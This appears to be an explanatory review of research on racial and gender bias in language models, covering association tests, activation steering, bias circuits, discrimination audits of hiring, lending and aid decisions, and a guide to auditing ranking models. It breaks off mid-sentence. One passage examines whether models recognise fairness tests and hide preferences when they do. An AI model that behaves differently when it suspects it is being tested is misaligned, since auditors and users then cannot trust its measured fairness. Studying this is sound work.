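The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to race, which lowered implicit bias to 42.4%. This is a less precise test of their explanation, because the examples taught more than the meaning of two words. One sample answer describes disparities in how employers enforce ethics policies, so the model may have learned to bring up discrimination whenever the words appeared. Fine-tuning the late layers or all layers also increased how often the model failed to give a clear answer, from 0.7% to about 17% of the time.

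Another problem with using the smaller model for the patching and the interventions is that it lacks the contrast between explicit and implicit bias that they are supposed to explain. Before fine-tuning, the aligned 8B model was biased on both kinds of prompt. It gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, while the 70B model did so for only 8.13%.

### What the names result implies

According to the paper's subtitle, alignment increases implicit bias. But the result for names suggests only that alignment made Llama 3 70B more likely to pair the *word* "black" with negative words. If the model treats "black" as a color, the pairing may come from the word's other uses rather than from beliefs about Black people. Even if alignment also raised the score for names, the aligned model's score was still below 50%, which indicates no bias against the Black names on this test.

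The researchers reply that they count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever produced it. That standard is reasonable for text that people will read, since a reader who sees "black" next to "guilty" can't inspect the model's activations. But it is a poor basis for predicting how the model would rank job applicants, where the cue to race would more often be a name than the word "black".

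The color reading probably doesn't explain everything. Weapons, like guilt, have no obvious link to the color black, and text about race may have shaped how the model uses the word "black" even when the word refers to a color. Running the same test with "Black people" and "White people" on both versions of the model would help separate these explanations.

*Aligned but Blind* proposes a broader hypothesis that safety training suppresses stereotypes mainly when the model recognizes that a prompt involves race. This hypothesis is better supported than the paper's subtitle. The result for names fits it, and so do the dialect experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models judged speakers harshly when the prompt didn't state their race. If the hypothesis is right, a model could treat Black and White names equally and still respond to subtler signs of race.

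### Equal decisions, different activations

Some models make equal decisions about two groups while representing them differently. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, favoring the applicant with the White name in 12 and the applicant with the Black name in 10.

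The average difference between the model's activations for the two groups grew from about 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. The difference was about 1% of the size of the activations both at layer 24, where it started to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked, so most of the growth between those layers reflects the activations getting larger. Tripathy and Buckmann instead describe the pattern as the model amplifying a demographic signal.

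Tripathy and Buckmann tested whether the difference could affect decisions by using it to steer the model. They took 32 approved applications with White names and pushed their activations toward the average for Black names. A push of 40 times the difference's natural size, applied in the middle layers, turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Pushing denied applications with Black names the other way produced few approvals. The asymmetry was reversed in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, so it does not reflect a prejudice shared by both models.

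The experiment shows that the difference is related to something the model uses in its decisions. At its natural size, the difference left approval rates equal, so the experiment does not show that the model discriminates in normal use. Tripathy and Buckmann also steered with differences between names of the same race, which had much less effect. However, those differences were smaller, so multiplying them by the same number produced a weaker intervention.

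In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) derived a vector for expertise from the difference between sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and sentences a beginner might write. Adding it to the activations of Gemma 2 2B raised the share of job applicants the model would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 24.8%. The expertise signal varied with applicants' race and gender, but hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups.

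The variation did not always follow a stereotype. For instance, when users asked Gemma 2 9B professional questions, the signal was relatively high if they described themselves as low-income, Hispanic or Black. The signal's meaning is also uncertain in Llama 3 8B, where rejected applicants often had a higher expertise score than accepted ones.

A model that can distinguish the names DeShawn and Jake has to represent them differently, but this difference did not measurably affect the models' behavior on these tasks. A developer could truthfully say that such a model treats the groups equally on these tasks, but not that it has lost its associations with them.

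### Looking for an "us and them" circuit

A circuit is a small set of connections inside a model that accounts for a particular behavior. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit behind social identity bias in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used 660 prompts such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", and scored the next-word prediction by the probability of happy words minus that of unhappy ones.

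Each connection, or edge, carries the output of one component to a later one. Patching every edge separately would be slow, since GPT-2 Large has 810,703 of them. Prama and colleagues instead estimated each edge's importance with edge attribution patching:

$$\text{score}=\left|\nabla_{a_{\text{dst}}}L\cdot\left(a_{\text{src}}^{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{src}}^{\text{corr}}\right)\right|$$

The term in brackets is the change in the sending component's output when the prompt changes. The gradient measures how sensitive the tone score *L* is to the receiving component. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of such methods, this approximation needs only two forward passes and one backward pass through the model.

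The result depends on how the prompt changes. Prama and colleagues tried swapping "we" for "they", but in their main experiments they replaced the group's name with "abc". The highest-scoring edges are therefore the ones through which naming a group, such as liberals, affects the tone, and not necessarily the ones that distinguish "us" from "them".

By the printed formula, the tone score for the next word was slightly more positive after "they" than after "we" in all four models (0.293 versus 0.277 in GPT-2 Small, for example). This is the opposite of the expected bias, unless the researchers reversed the sign for outgroup prompts. Continuations of 30 tokens did show the expected bias.

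The attribution scores are concentrated in a small share of the edges, mostly in the middle and late layers. In GPT-2 Small and Llama 3 8B, removing the top 5% of edges cut the total attribution score by at least 90%. However, the top 30 edges alone do not reproduce most of the behavior. When Prama and colleagues kept only those edges, the tone score differed from the full model's by 61 to 86%.

### How the circuits shift after training

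Prama and colleagues next compared the top 300 edges in the circuits for "we" and "they" prompts. The two circuits shared 76% of these edges in GPT-2 Small, 69% in GPT-2 Large, 51% in Llama 2 and 33% in Llama 3. If the differences between the circuits are real, they would fit Brewer's view that ingroup favoritism and outgroup hostility are separate.

They then retrained the models either with the neutralization training from their earlier work or on the complete works of Shakespeare, which are unrelated to the prompts. After neutralization, GPT-2 Small kept 98% of its top edges, although the training is meant to change this behavior. Llama 3 kept none of its ingroup edges but 84% of those in a combined circuit for both kinds of prompt. Training on Shakespeare also changed the circuits substantially in some models. Llama 2 kept only 2% of its ingroup edges, and GPT-2 Large kept 10% of its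 outgroup edges.

Unrelated training can replace nearly an entire circuit, so a change after debiasing is not evidence that debiasing reorganized the bias. Some of the changes may not come from training. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated circuit searches on resampled data without changing the model. On average, 56% of the distinct edges across two circuits appeared in both. If each circuit had 300 edges, about 72% of its edges would also be in the other, which is close to the overlap between the "we" and "they" circuits in the GPT-2 models. The near-zero overlaps are much lower, but Méloux and colleagues studied other tasks and found that circuits were less stable in larger models. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that rewording the prompts can also change a circuit substantially.

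Even a real change in a circuit's edges may not change what the model computes. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task, using words that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits looked different, but edges found with one set of words also worked for the others. To show that debiasing changed how a model processes "us" and "them", researchers would need to test the original model's circuit in the debiased model, as well as counting the edges that the two models' circuits share.

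### What patching costs

Prama and colleagues also patched the top 1% of edges and measured what else the models lost. As a control, they patched the same number of randomly chosen active edges. In HellaSwag, one of their tests of general ability, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage.

| Model | Fall in bias, top edges | Fall in bias, random edges | Fall in HellaSwag, top edges | Fall in HellaSwag, random edges |
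|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3% | 2% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 15% | 6% | 24% | 29% |
| Llama 2 7B | 26% | 6% | 64% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 10% | 54% | 50% |

The top edges influenced the bias score more than random ones did, so the ranking was relevant to bias. But the models became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Their perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse, rose by about 440 in GPT-2 Small and by more than 100,000 in Llama 3.

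In the researchers' control, patching random edges lowered HellaSwag scores about as much as patching the bias-related edges, and raised perplexity even more. The losses show that patching hundreds or thousands of edges at once damages a model, whichever edges they are. They don't support the researchers' conclusion that the bias is entangled with general language ability.

A more selective method did much less harm. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many more interpretable features. They had Gemma 2 9B assign races or genders to professions, much as in an association test, and switched off the features most involved in its answers. This reduced race and gender stereotypes without making the model worse at recognizing which names belong to which group. In one case, stereotyping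 of professions fell by 6% while accuracy on names rose slightly. However, removing features selected in the same way increased bias about education.

That result is the best evidence here that a developer could weaken a stereotype without erasing a model's knowledge of social groups, though the reduction was small and shown in only one model. All the interventions in this section used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, none of them close to the current frontier. Outside researchers usually can't see the weights of frontier models.

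## Discrimination audits of hiring, lending and aid decisions

A paired audit submits applications that are identical except for a cue to group membership, such as a name. Tripathy and Buckmann ran one by changing only the names on mortgage applications. Paired audits measure how a system treats people, which word associations and activations can't show on their own. Several large audits from 2026 found little or no effect of race or gender, while association tests had found large effects in models of similar age.

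### Identical résumés, different names

Economists tested employers this way long before anyone tested language models. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to over 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. Half of the résumés had white-sounding names such as Emily Walsh, and half had Black-sounding names such as Lakisha Washington. They took the first names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped any that people in a Chicago survey didn't associate with the expected race. Because they assigned the names at random, any gap in responses beyond chance had to come from the names.

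Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. Having a White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black names.

Earlier studies sent matched pairs of actors to job interviews, but the actors knew the study's purpose and could never be identical. Résumés avoid both problems. However, a name signals race only indirectly, and Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that some employers may not have noticed the name or connected it with race, a doubt that also applies to language models.

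Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The average gap between men and women was not significant, but the gap varied more between companies than the racial gap did, because some companies favored men and others favored women. Pooling results from several language models can hide opposite biases in the same way.

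### Conflicting results

Audits of language models disagree on who benefits. Of the eight earlier audits listed in *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), two found that models favored women and minorities, four found that models penalized them, and two had mixed results. In one of the mixed audits, models preferred candidates with female names when choosing from a group, but gave women lower salaries than equally qualified men when judging one person at a time.

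These audits used different models, applications, cues and questions, so comparing them can't show which of these differences affected the results. Three audits from 2026 each held more of the design constant.

### Fourteen models and one reversal

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models the same hiring task. They built four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real entry-level job postings, which produced 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names suggested different races. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. A similar comparison of men and women covered 13 of the models.

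These are the results for six of them. A positive number means the model favored White or male candidates, and a negative one means it favored Black or female candidates.

| Model | Release | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
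| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored White candidates about as much as the large employers did. It accepted 91% of all candidates, so a gap of 2.12 points means it rejected Black candidates about a quarter more often than White ones. None of the 13 newer models significantly favored White candidates, and nine significantly favored Black candidates, or seven after a strict correction for testing many models.

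Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between model generations and suggest that changes in alignment training caused it. However, the older generation includes only GPT-3.5, which had also been trained on human feedback, so the presence of such training can't explain the change. The evidence that recent models rarely favor White or male names in this task is much stronger because it comes from models by eight developers.

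Names can affect individual decisions even when the overall gap is near zero. GPT-5.4 mini reached different decisions in 1,775 pairs, or about 7%, but 871 of these favored the White candidate and 904 the Black one. Some of the differences may be random, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs even with settings meant to prevent it. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which a clinical agent changed its action in 8.7% of identical reruns. They recommend measuring this random variation before treating a changed answer as bias.

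The result also depends on what the model has to decide. GPT-4o mini favored women for interviews but estimated higher salaries for men in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, keeping work history, education and skills the same. All five models tested estimated salaries 1 to 3% higher for the male versions.

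Besides names and pronouns, those versions differed in their descriptions, such as "technical lead" for the men and "people manager" for the women. When Keita and colleagues made the descriptions identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior HR expert. So a model can favor women in one step of hiring and men in another.

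### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk tested fourteen models on 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, using names that signaled the claimant's race and gender. The test kept the requests and models the same but changed the form of the question. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals together, and divided $10,000 among the claimants.

Minority claimants were rated slightly higher than White claimants, by 0.09 points for Black claimants, 0.06 for Hispanic claimants and 0.05 for Asian claimants. In the rankings, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower than White claimants, equivalent to dropping one place in every fifteen rankings. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 positions lower, though the interval just included zero, and Black claimants had no detectable penalty.

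The change of direction is therefore clear only for Asian claimants. The models rated appeals separately but ranked them side by side, so either the comparison or the type of answer could have caused the change.

Some groups of appeals were transparent, with the same story under different names. Others formed a disguised audit, a paired audit in which qualifications also vary so that no single prompt looks like a bias test. In this case, the claimants' stories varied instead of their qualifications. The stories were balanced across races so that an effect of race could still be measured over many prompts.

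The typical model always divided the money equally among claimants of different races when their stories were identical, but did so in only 2% of cases when the stories differed. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. The larger gap is about 5% of an equal share among four people.

Lukk concludes that transparent audits understate the disparities models produce. That may be true, but the $121 average gap is probably too high an estimate of the bias in disguised audits. It averages the size of each model's gap regardless of which group benefited, so random differences add to it instead of canceling out. A model has many such differences if it responds to varied stories, but none if it always divides money equally. Comparing claimants of the same race, with arbitrary group labels, would show how large a gap chance alone produces.

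The claimants' stories affected how much they received far more than their names did. People whose hardship had an outside cause received $469 more on average than people who had caused their own. Those with a stigmatized problem, such as drinking, received $795 more if they said they were taking steps to recover.

### Three decisions in three formats

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to two open-weight models (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) and three proprietary ones (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra). They combined 12 basic applications in each domain with 40 names.

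The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four applications at a time. The instructions for ranking allowed ties. The rankings came in four types:

| Applications | What differed between the four candidates |
|---|---|
| Identical | Race, signaled by name |
| Identical | A hobby or neighborhood |
| Different in quality | Race, signaled by name |
| Different in quality | Names from the same racial and gender group |

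In the third type, the disguised audit, each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position on the list, so neither quality nor position could favor one race overall. The last type is a placebo, which shows how large a gap appears when the groups do not differ.

The researchers planned 36 comparisons. In each domain and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men. With 36 tests at the usual 5% level, about two would look significant by chance, so they applied a standard correction, and none remained significant. The test they had chosen as most important was whether the effect of a Black name in hiring changed between rating and ranking. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations (95% interval −0.15 to 0.17).

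The ratings leaned slightly in the direction Lukk had found, with Black applicants scoring 0.047 points higher than White ones in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending. Both intervals excluded zero before the correction. Together with the results of Gao and colleagues, this makes a small preference for Black names in separate judgments fairly plausible. Turning on reasoning in two of the models reduced Black applicants' average advantage in hiring from 0.075 to 0.009 points, though this test was exploratory.

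In the disguised hiring rankings, the initial difference between Black and White applicants was 0.03 positions, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.20. This interval is too wide to rule out a penalty of the size Lukk reported.

### How small an effect could the audit have missed?

Any audit has a detection floor, the smallest difference that an audit of its size could reliably find. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it is roughly

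$$2.8 \times \text{SE}$$

where SE is the standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary between repeated audits. Vohra and Ravikiran report these floors:

| Domain | Ratings (points) | Disguised rankings (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.064 | 0.251, then 0.074 with more data |
| Lending | 0.042 | 0.132 |
| Triage | 0.026 | 0.232 |

They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to check that their analysis would find them. It estimated a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated differences of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but could not distinguish either estimate from zero. The audit would have detected a large bias in these rankings, but not necessarily one as small as those in dispute.

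An ordinary significance test can't show that an effect is absent. For that, the researchers used an equivalence test, which asks whether the whole plausible range of the difference is too small to matter. For a measured difference *d* and a chosen limit *m*, the test requires

$$-m < d-1.645\,\text{SE} \quad\text{and}\quad d+1.645\,\text{SE} < m$$

They set the limits at the sizes of Lukk's effects: 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. The hiring ratings passed, with a largest plausible difference of 0.084 points. The hiring rankings failed at first, so the researchers collected four times as much new data. The combined difference was 0.008 positions with a standard error of 0.027, and the upper end of the range was

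$$0.008+1.645\times0.027=0.052$$

This is below the limit of 0.067. The researchers disclose that they ordered the extra data after seeing the first result. In lending and triage, the uncertainty was too large for the rankings to pass, whatever the measured difference. The audit therefore rules out effects of the published size for ratings in all three domains, but for rankings only in hiring.

That exclusion applies only to the gap between Black and White applicants, which the extra data bounded, while the ranking penalty in Lukk's study fell on Asian claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran also reran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. The differences for Asian claimants in rankings and Black claimants in ratings went in the same directions as before, but both intervals included zero. The reversal might be specific to charitable aid or partly due to chance.

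A paired audit also holds qualifications constant, though they differ in real applicant pools. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) instead used 60,884 generated résumés whose names, education and experience followed US population patterns. In six of 120 combinations of model, job, résumé format and group characteristic, the total gap was close to zero because two effects canceled out, so an audit of total outcomes alone would miss both. For instance, a model might favor women directly but also favor longer work histories, giving men an equal advantage.

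### Ties, test recognition and list order

When the four applications were identical, the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit tied them every time, so a transparent ranking gave no information about bias. The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties don't by themselves show that the models had recognized a test of racial bias and were hiding a preference.

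This comparison casts doubt on one of Lukk's arguments. Lukk found that models rarely divided money equally between otherwise matching appeals that gave different reasons for the hardship, and took this as a sign that equal division was specific to race and gender. A hobby is a better control because, unlike the reason for a hardship, it can't affect how much help someone seems to deserve. The models may divide money equally because the cases are otherwise identical.

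To measure recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked about its purpose. They used a multiple-choice question and an open one, with these results:

| Request | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, open question |
|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical applications, different hobbies or neighborhoods | 100% | 89% |
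| Disguised audit | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo | 74% | 5% |

The models chose "fairness test" for most of the placebo requests, which compared no groups, so the multiple-choice question must have suggested the answer. Answers to the open question are more credible, and they indicate that models readily recognize transparent tests but seldom recognize disguised ones. But a model that identifies a test when asked later may not have considered that it was being tested while it ranked the applicants. And because the models also took the hobby comparisons for fairness tests, the audit can't show whether recognition caused the ties.

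The models almost never described the disguised rankings as bias tests, so recognition of the test is a poor explanation for the missing racial gaps in those rankings. The same applies to single applications, which no model described as bias tests when asked the open question.

Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, but the difference between the two effects was uncertain, so list order may not matter more than group membership. List order had a much smaller effect here than in Żatuchin's reanalysis of choices between human and AI descriptions.

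The audit balanced the order across races, so being listed first could not favor any of them. When an employer sorts applications by surname or arrival time, the order could favor one group. If members of one group came first in 40% of four-person lists and members of another in 10%, the effect of being listed first would by itself put the groups about 0.03 positions apart.

The researchers also nearly reported a false racial effect. When they reworded the rating instructions, Black applicants appeared to score about 0.4 points lower than White applicants (3.01 against 3.43 with one wording). An error in assigning names had given the Black applicants weaker applications. After the researchers reassigned the names evenly, the gap disappeared (3.23 against 3.17 with the same wording).

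### Why association tests find larger effects

Scores from association tests and hiring audits are not directly comparable. An association score of 0.5 describes how a model sorts words, while a callback gap of 0.5 percentage points means one extra interview per 200 applicants. The results can also differ in direction, since hiring audits often find a slight preference for the group that the stereotype disadvantages.

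**Newer models.** Strong associations persist in models more recent than the 2023 and 2024 ones that Bai and colleagues tested. Oldenhof and colleagues found the strongest associations in the larger and newer models they tested, including GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 mini had no significant race or gender gap in the audit by Gao and colleagues, but when Kumar and colleagues had it fill in blanks, almost every answer followed a stereotype. Reasoning weakens some models' associations, but it doesn't explain this contrast. Vohra and Ravikiran switched reasoning off in four of their five models and still found no significant gaps.

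Association tests often state the groups, while audits rely on the model to infer them, and a first name can be a weak cue. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to guess users' race. The model answered "Black" for 99.3% of prompts that stated the user was Black, but for 8.6 to 35.6% of prompts with distinctively Black first names, depending on the list of names.

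If a name affects a decision only when the model reads it as Black, the measured gap is

$$\text{gap}=q\,\delta$$

where *q* is the share of names read that way and $\delta$ is the effect on those applicants. The interval for yes-or-no hiring decisions in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit allows a penalty of up to 0.5 points. If *q* were 8.6%, that could hide a penalty of almost 6 points for the applicants whose names registered. At 35.6%, it could hide only 1.4 points. These are rough figures, because the audit used full names and did not test how the models read them. GPT-5.2 could also answer "Unknown", so it may sometimes have declined to guess a race that it had in fact picked up.

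However, weak cues can't be the whole explanation. Names and accents were enough to produce strongly stereotyped job recommendations in Bai and colleagues' decision test. Young and Matthews used both names and explicit statements of race in an audit of pain treatment, and found no significant differences after correction in 1,386 comparisons across 24 model configurations, though their estimates for opioid decisions were imprecise.

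Stronger cues don't reliably reveal a hidden penalty either. GPT-5.2 advised users it inferred were Black to ask for salaries $1,239 higher than users it inferred were White. Tonneau and colleagues tested three models on three kinds of advice, and in eight of the nine combinations the direction of the racial gap depended on which cue was used. One cue was dialect, which also changes the wording of the request.

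The same preference can look extreme in an association test and negligible when a model also sees real qualifications, because association tests give the model almost no information about people except their group. Suppose a model gives men a bonus of 0.1 points. If it has to choose between a man and a woman who are otherwise equal, the man always wins. If the difference in their qualifications is equally likely to fall anywhere between −5 and +5 points, the bonus matters only when the woman is ahead by less than 0.1 points, and the man wins 51% of the time.

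*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) provides some support. Its questions suggest a person's group through indirect cues. The models' bias was concentrated in questions that didn't contain enough information to answer, and was close to zero when the text made the answer clear. Hiring falls between these cases because a résumé contains relevant information but doesn't fully determine the decision.

Qualifications don't always prevent a large bias. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a 2024 audit by Wilson and Caliskan found that résumé search systems favored White-associated names in 85% of comparisons. Those systems matched résumés using embeddings rather than having a chatbot judge them, so the three 2026 audits provide little evidence about them. The 85% figure measures how often White-associated names had an advantage, not how large the advantage was.

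Association tests require a model to assign every word to someone, while Vohra and Ravikiran's audit let models rank candidates equally. The researchers allowed ties because they expected a forced ranking of identical applications to reflect only list order. But with the order balanced, any pattern remaining in forced rankings would reveal a preference between groups.

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models pairs of résumés with the same qualifications but different wording, and signaled race and gender through names or through items such as awards from professional associations. When the models had to choose one résumé from a pair, they selected White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Forcing a choice can therefore expose a preference that ties would hide, but the preference in this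 study was the opposite of the usual stereotype. The models also preferred women and Black candidates when they were allowed to abstain.

**Tasks that mirror stereotypes.** This explanation best fits the direction of the results. When a model gives Ben the management workshop and Julia the wedding workshop, it is matching people to topics. In a hiring audit, it judges whether one person is better than another for the same job. A model could link women with weddings without rating them lower as accountants, and developers may have trained it to favor women slightly whenever it judges applicants. The medical decisions studied by Hirsch and colleagues fit this explanation, because the group that models favored depended on the type of care.

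A model that rates men and women equally could still do harm by steering them toward different jobs, and most of these audits didn't test for that. Keita and colleagues did ask for job recommendations, and found a slight tilt toward managerial jobs for the male versions.

### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

None of these studies ran a full association test and a realistic hiring audit on the same models with the same groups. Doing so would be the obvious starting point. Researchers could then change one feature at a time:

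| Explanation | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Newer models | Both kinds of test on older and newer models from the same developer |
| Weak cues | The same applications with a name or a stated group, plus a check of which group the model infers |
| Real qualifications | Candidates with no details, equal qualifications and increasingly unequal ones |
| Permitted ties | The same equally qualified candidates with and without the option of a tie, in every order |
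| Stereotyped tasks | The same candidates competing for one job, then divided between two jobs that a stereotype links to different groups |

The last comparison may be the most useful. If a model ranked Ben and Julia equally for one vacancy, but usually made Ben the operations manager and Julia the events coordinator when their résumés were the same, its bias would lie in matching people to roles. If it divided the roles evenly once it had real résumés, lack of information would better explain the earlier results. Researchers should forbid ties in both versions, since only one person can hold each job.

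## How to audit a ranking model that claims to be neutral

A ranking model puts people, documents or posts in order. Recruiters use such models to search for candidates, and social media companies use them to arrange feeds. A developer who calls one neutral may mean any of several things, and a model can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

The simplest claim of neutrality is that the model does not use group labels. After users complained about their visibility, a LinkedIn spokesperson told The Independent that the company's algorithms "do not use gender as a ranking signal". A developer may also claim that changing only an applicant's group would not change the order. A paired audit tests this claim. Another possible claim is that groups get similarly prominent places in the ranking (similar exposure). For feeds and search engines, neutrality often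 means favoring no political side.

Suppose a model ranks four job applicants by years of unbroken employment, and the order is Tom, Paul, Mary, Ruth. Mary and Ruth took time off to raise children. The model ignores gender, and swapping the names on the résumés would not change how the résumés rank. But both women rank below both men, so the model gives the women less exposure than the men.

The developer could reduce this gap by alternating men and women, but the model would then no longer ignore gender. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes how LinkedIn took a similar approach to make its candidate search, Recruiter, fairer. According to *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), the goal was for the gender mix near the top to match that of all the job seekers who met the recruiter's requirements. LinkedIn now defends a different product by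 saying that it doesn't use gender.

Some LinkedIn users have run their own tests. GlobeSt's *Women Rethink How to Be Seen on LinkedIn* (2026) reports that several prominent users became more visible after changing their pronouns or gender field, or after adopting language they considered masculine. Others, including some women of color, found that their visibility didn't improve or even dropped when they tried to appear as white men. These tests are weak evidence about LinkedIn's claim, because one person's reach varies for many reasons and a model that ignores the gender field could still rank posts differently based on their language.

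A feed can also favor a political side without using any political information. If it ranks posts by predicted replies, and one party's supporters write posts that start more arguments, those posts will rank higher. Whether this counts as bias depends on whether the auditor compares posts that are alike except for their politics or all the posts from each side.

### Measuring a gap in a ranking

Let $r_i$ be the position of applicant *i*, with 1 at the top. The mean rank difference between groups *A* and *B* is

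$$D=\bar r_B-\bar r_A$$

and a positive value means that group *B* tends to rank lower. This measure treats a drop from first to second place the same as a drop from 99th to 100th. Exposure gives more weight to the top places, which people are more likely to look at. A common version is

$$E_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\frac{1}{\log_2(r_i+1)}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of applicants in group *g*. First place is worth 1, second 0.63, third 0.50 and fourth 0.43. These weights are a convention, and an auditor who knows how often people click on each position should use that instead.

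The shortlisting ratio is the share of one group that reaches the shortlist divided by the share of the other. Under the four-fifths rule in US guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.80 counts as a sign of adverse impact.

The three measures can disagree about the same ranking. This table assumes a shortlist of three:

| Order | Mean rank difference (women minus men) | Exposure (women divided by men) | Shortlisting ratio (women divided by men) |
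|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, Paul, Mary, Ruth | 2 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| Tom, Mary, Ruth, Paul | 0 | 0.79 | 2 |

In the second order, men and women have the same average rank. Exposure still favors the men because Tom comes first, while the shortlisting ratio favors the women because only Paul misses the shortlist. The shortlisting ratio matters most if a recruiter always interviews the top three, but exposure is the better measure if people scroll down until they lose interest.

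None of these measures accounts for qualifications. If the women in a pool are better qualified than the men, equal exposure could indicate bias. Auditors therefore need to compare equally qualified applicants or adjust for differences in qualifications.

### An audit, step by step

1. Before collecting data, decide which claim to test and how small a gap would still matter.
2. Signal group membership in several ways, such as names, explicit statements and memberships of associations, and check which group the model infers. Include both human- and AI-written applications, since a preference for AI-written text can disadvantage a group that uses it less.
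3. Ask for decisions in the format that the deployed system uses, and in at least one other. Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear change when models submitted decisions by calling a software function instead of writing a number, but they warn that a result in one format does not certify a model for another.
4. Vary qualifications as well as names, because models easily recognize a set of identical applications as a bias test. Randomize the order of the applications, and give every group the same mix of qualifications and starting positions.
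5. Include some sets in which the groups don't differ, and some with a planted disparity. Editing the model's rankings to push one group down tests the analysis. Instructing a copy of the model to favor one group tests the whole audit.
6. Report the detection floor beside every result.
7. Record each applicant's group, starting position, rank and outcome, including ties and refusals. Total counts of each outcome can hide bias, as they did in Lee's simulation of model agents.

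*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a study by Pavlopoulos that used some of these safeguards. The study included cases with a known effect, tests of whether any gap was too small to matter, and changes to the prompt. Across 30,384 evaluations, the effects of gender and race were close to zero, although some combinations of model and context produced small effects.

A model that ranked applicants at random would treat every group alike, so it could pass all these tests and still be useless. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) uses the term "Illusion of Neutrality" for screening tools that look unbiased only because they can't assess applicants. An auditor should therefore also check whether the model ranks better applicants higher.

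Castleman and colleagues added qualifications to résumés, or removed them, based on real job advertisements. When a single qualification separated two candidates, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one in 87 to 93% of cases, depending on which model had written the résumés. GPT-4o mini did so in 50 to 59%. When most models failed, they usually abstained rather than choosing the wrong candidate. Abstaining on close calls may look even-handed, but it leaves the decision to a person or another system, so the audit should cover that decision too.

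### How many rankings an audit needs

Suppose four equally good applicants appear in each ranking and the model orders them at random. There are six possible pairs of positions. Three are one place apart, two are two places apart and one is three places apart. The average difference between two particular applicants is zero, so the variance is the average squared difference:

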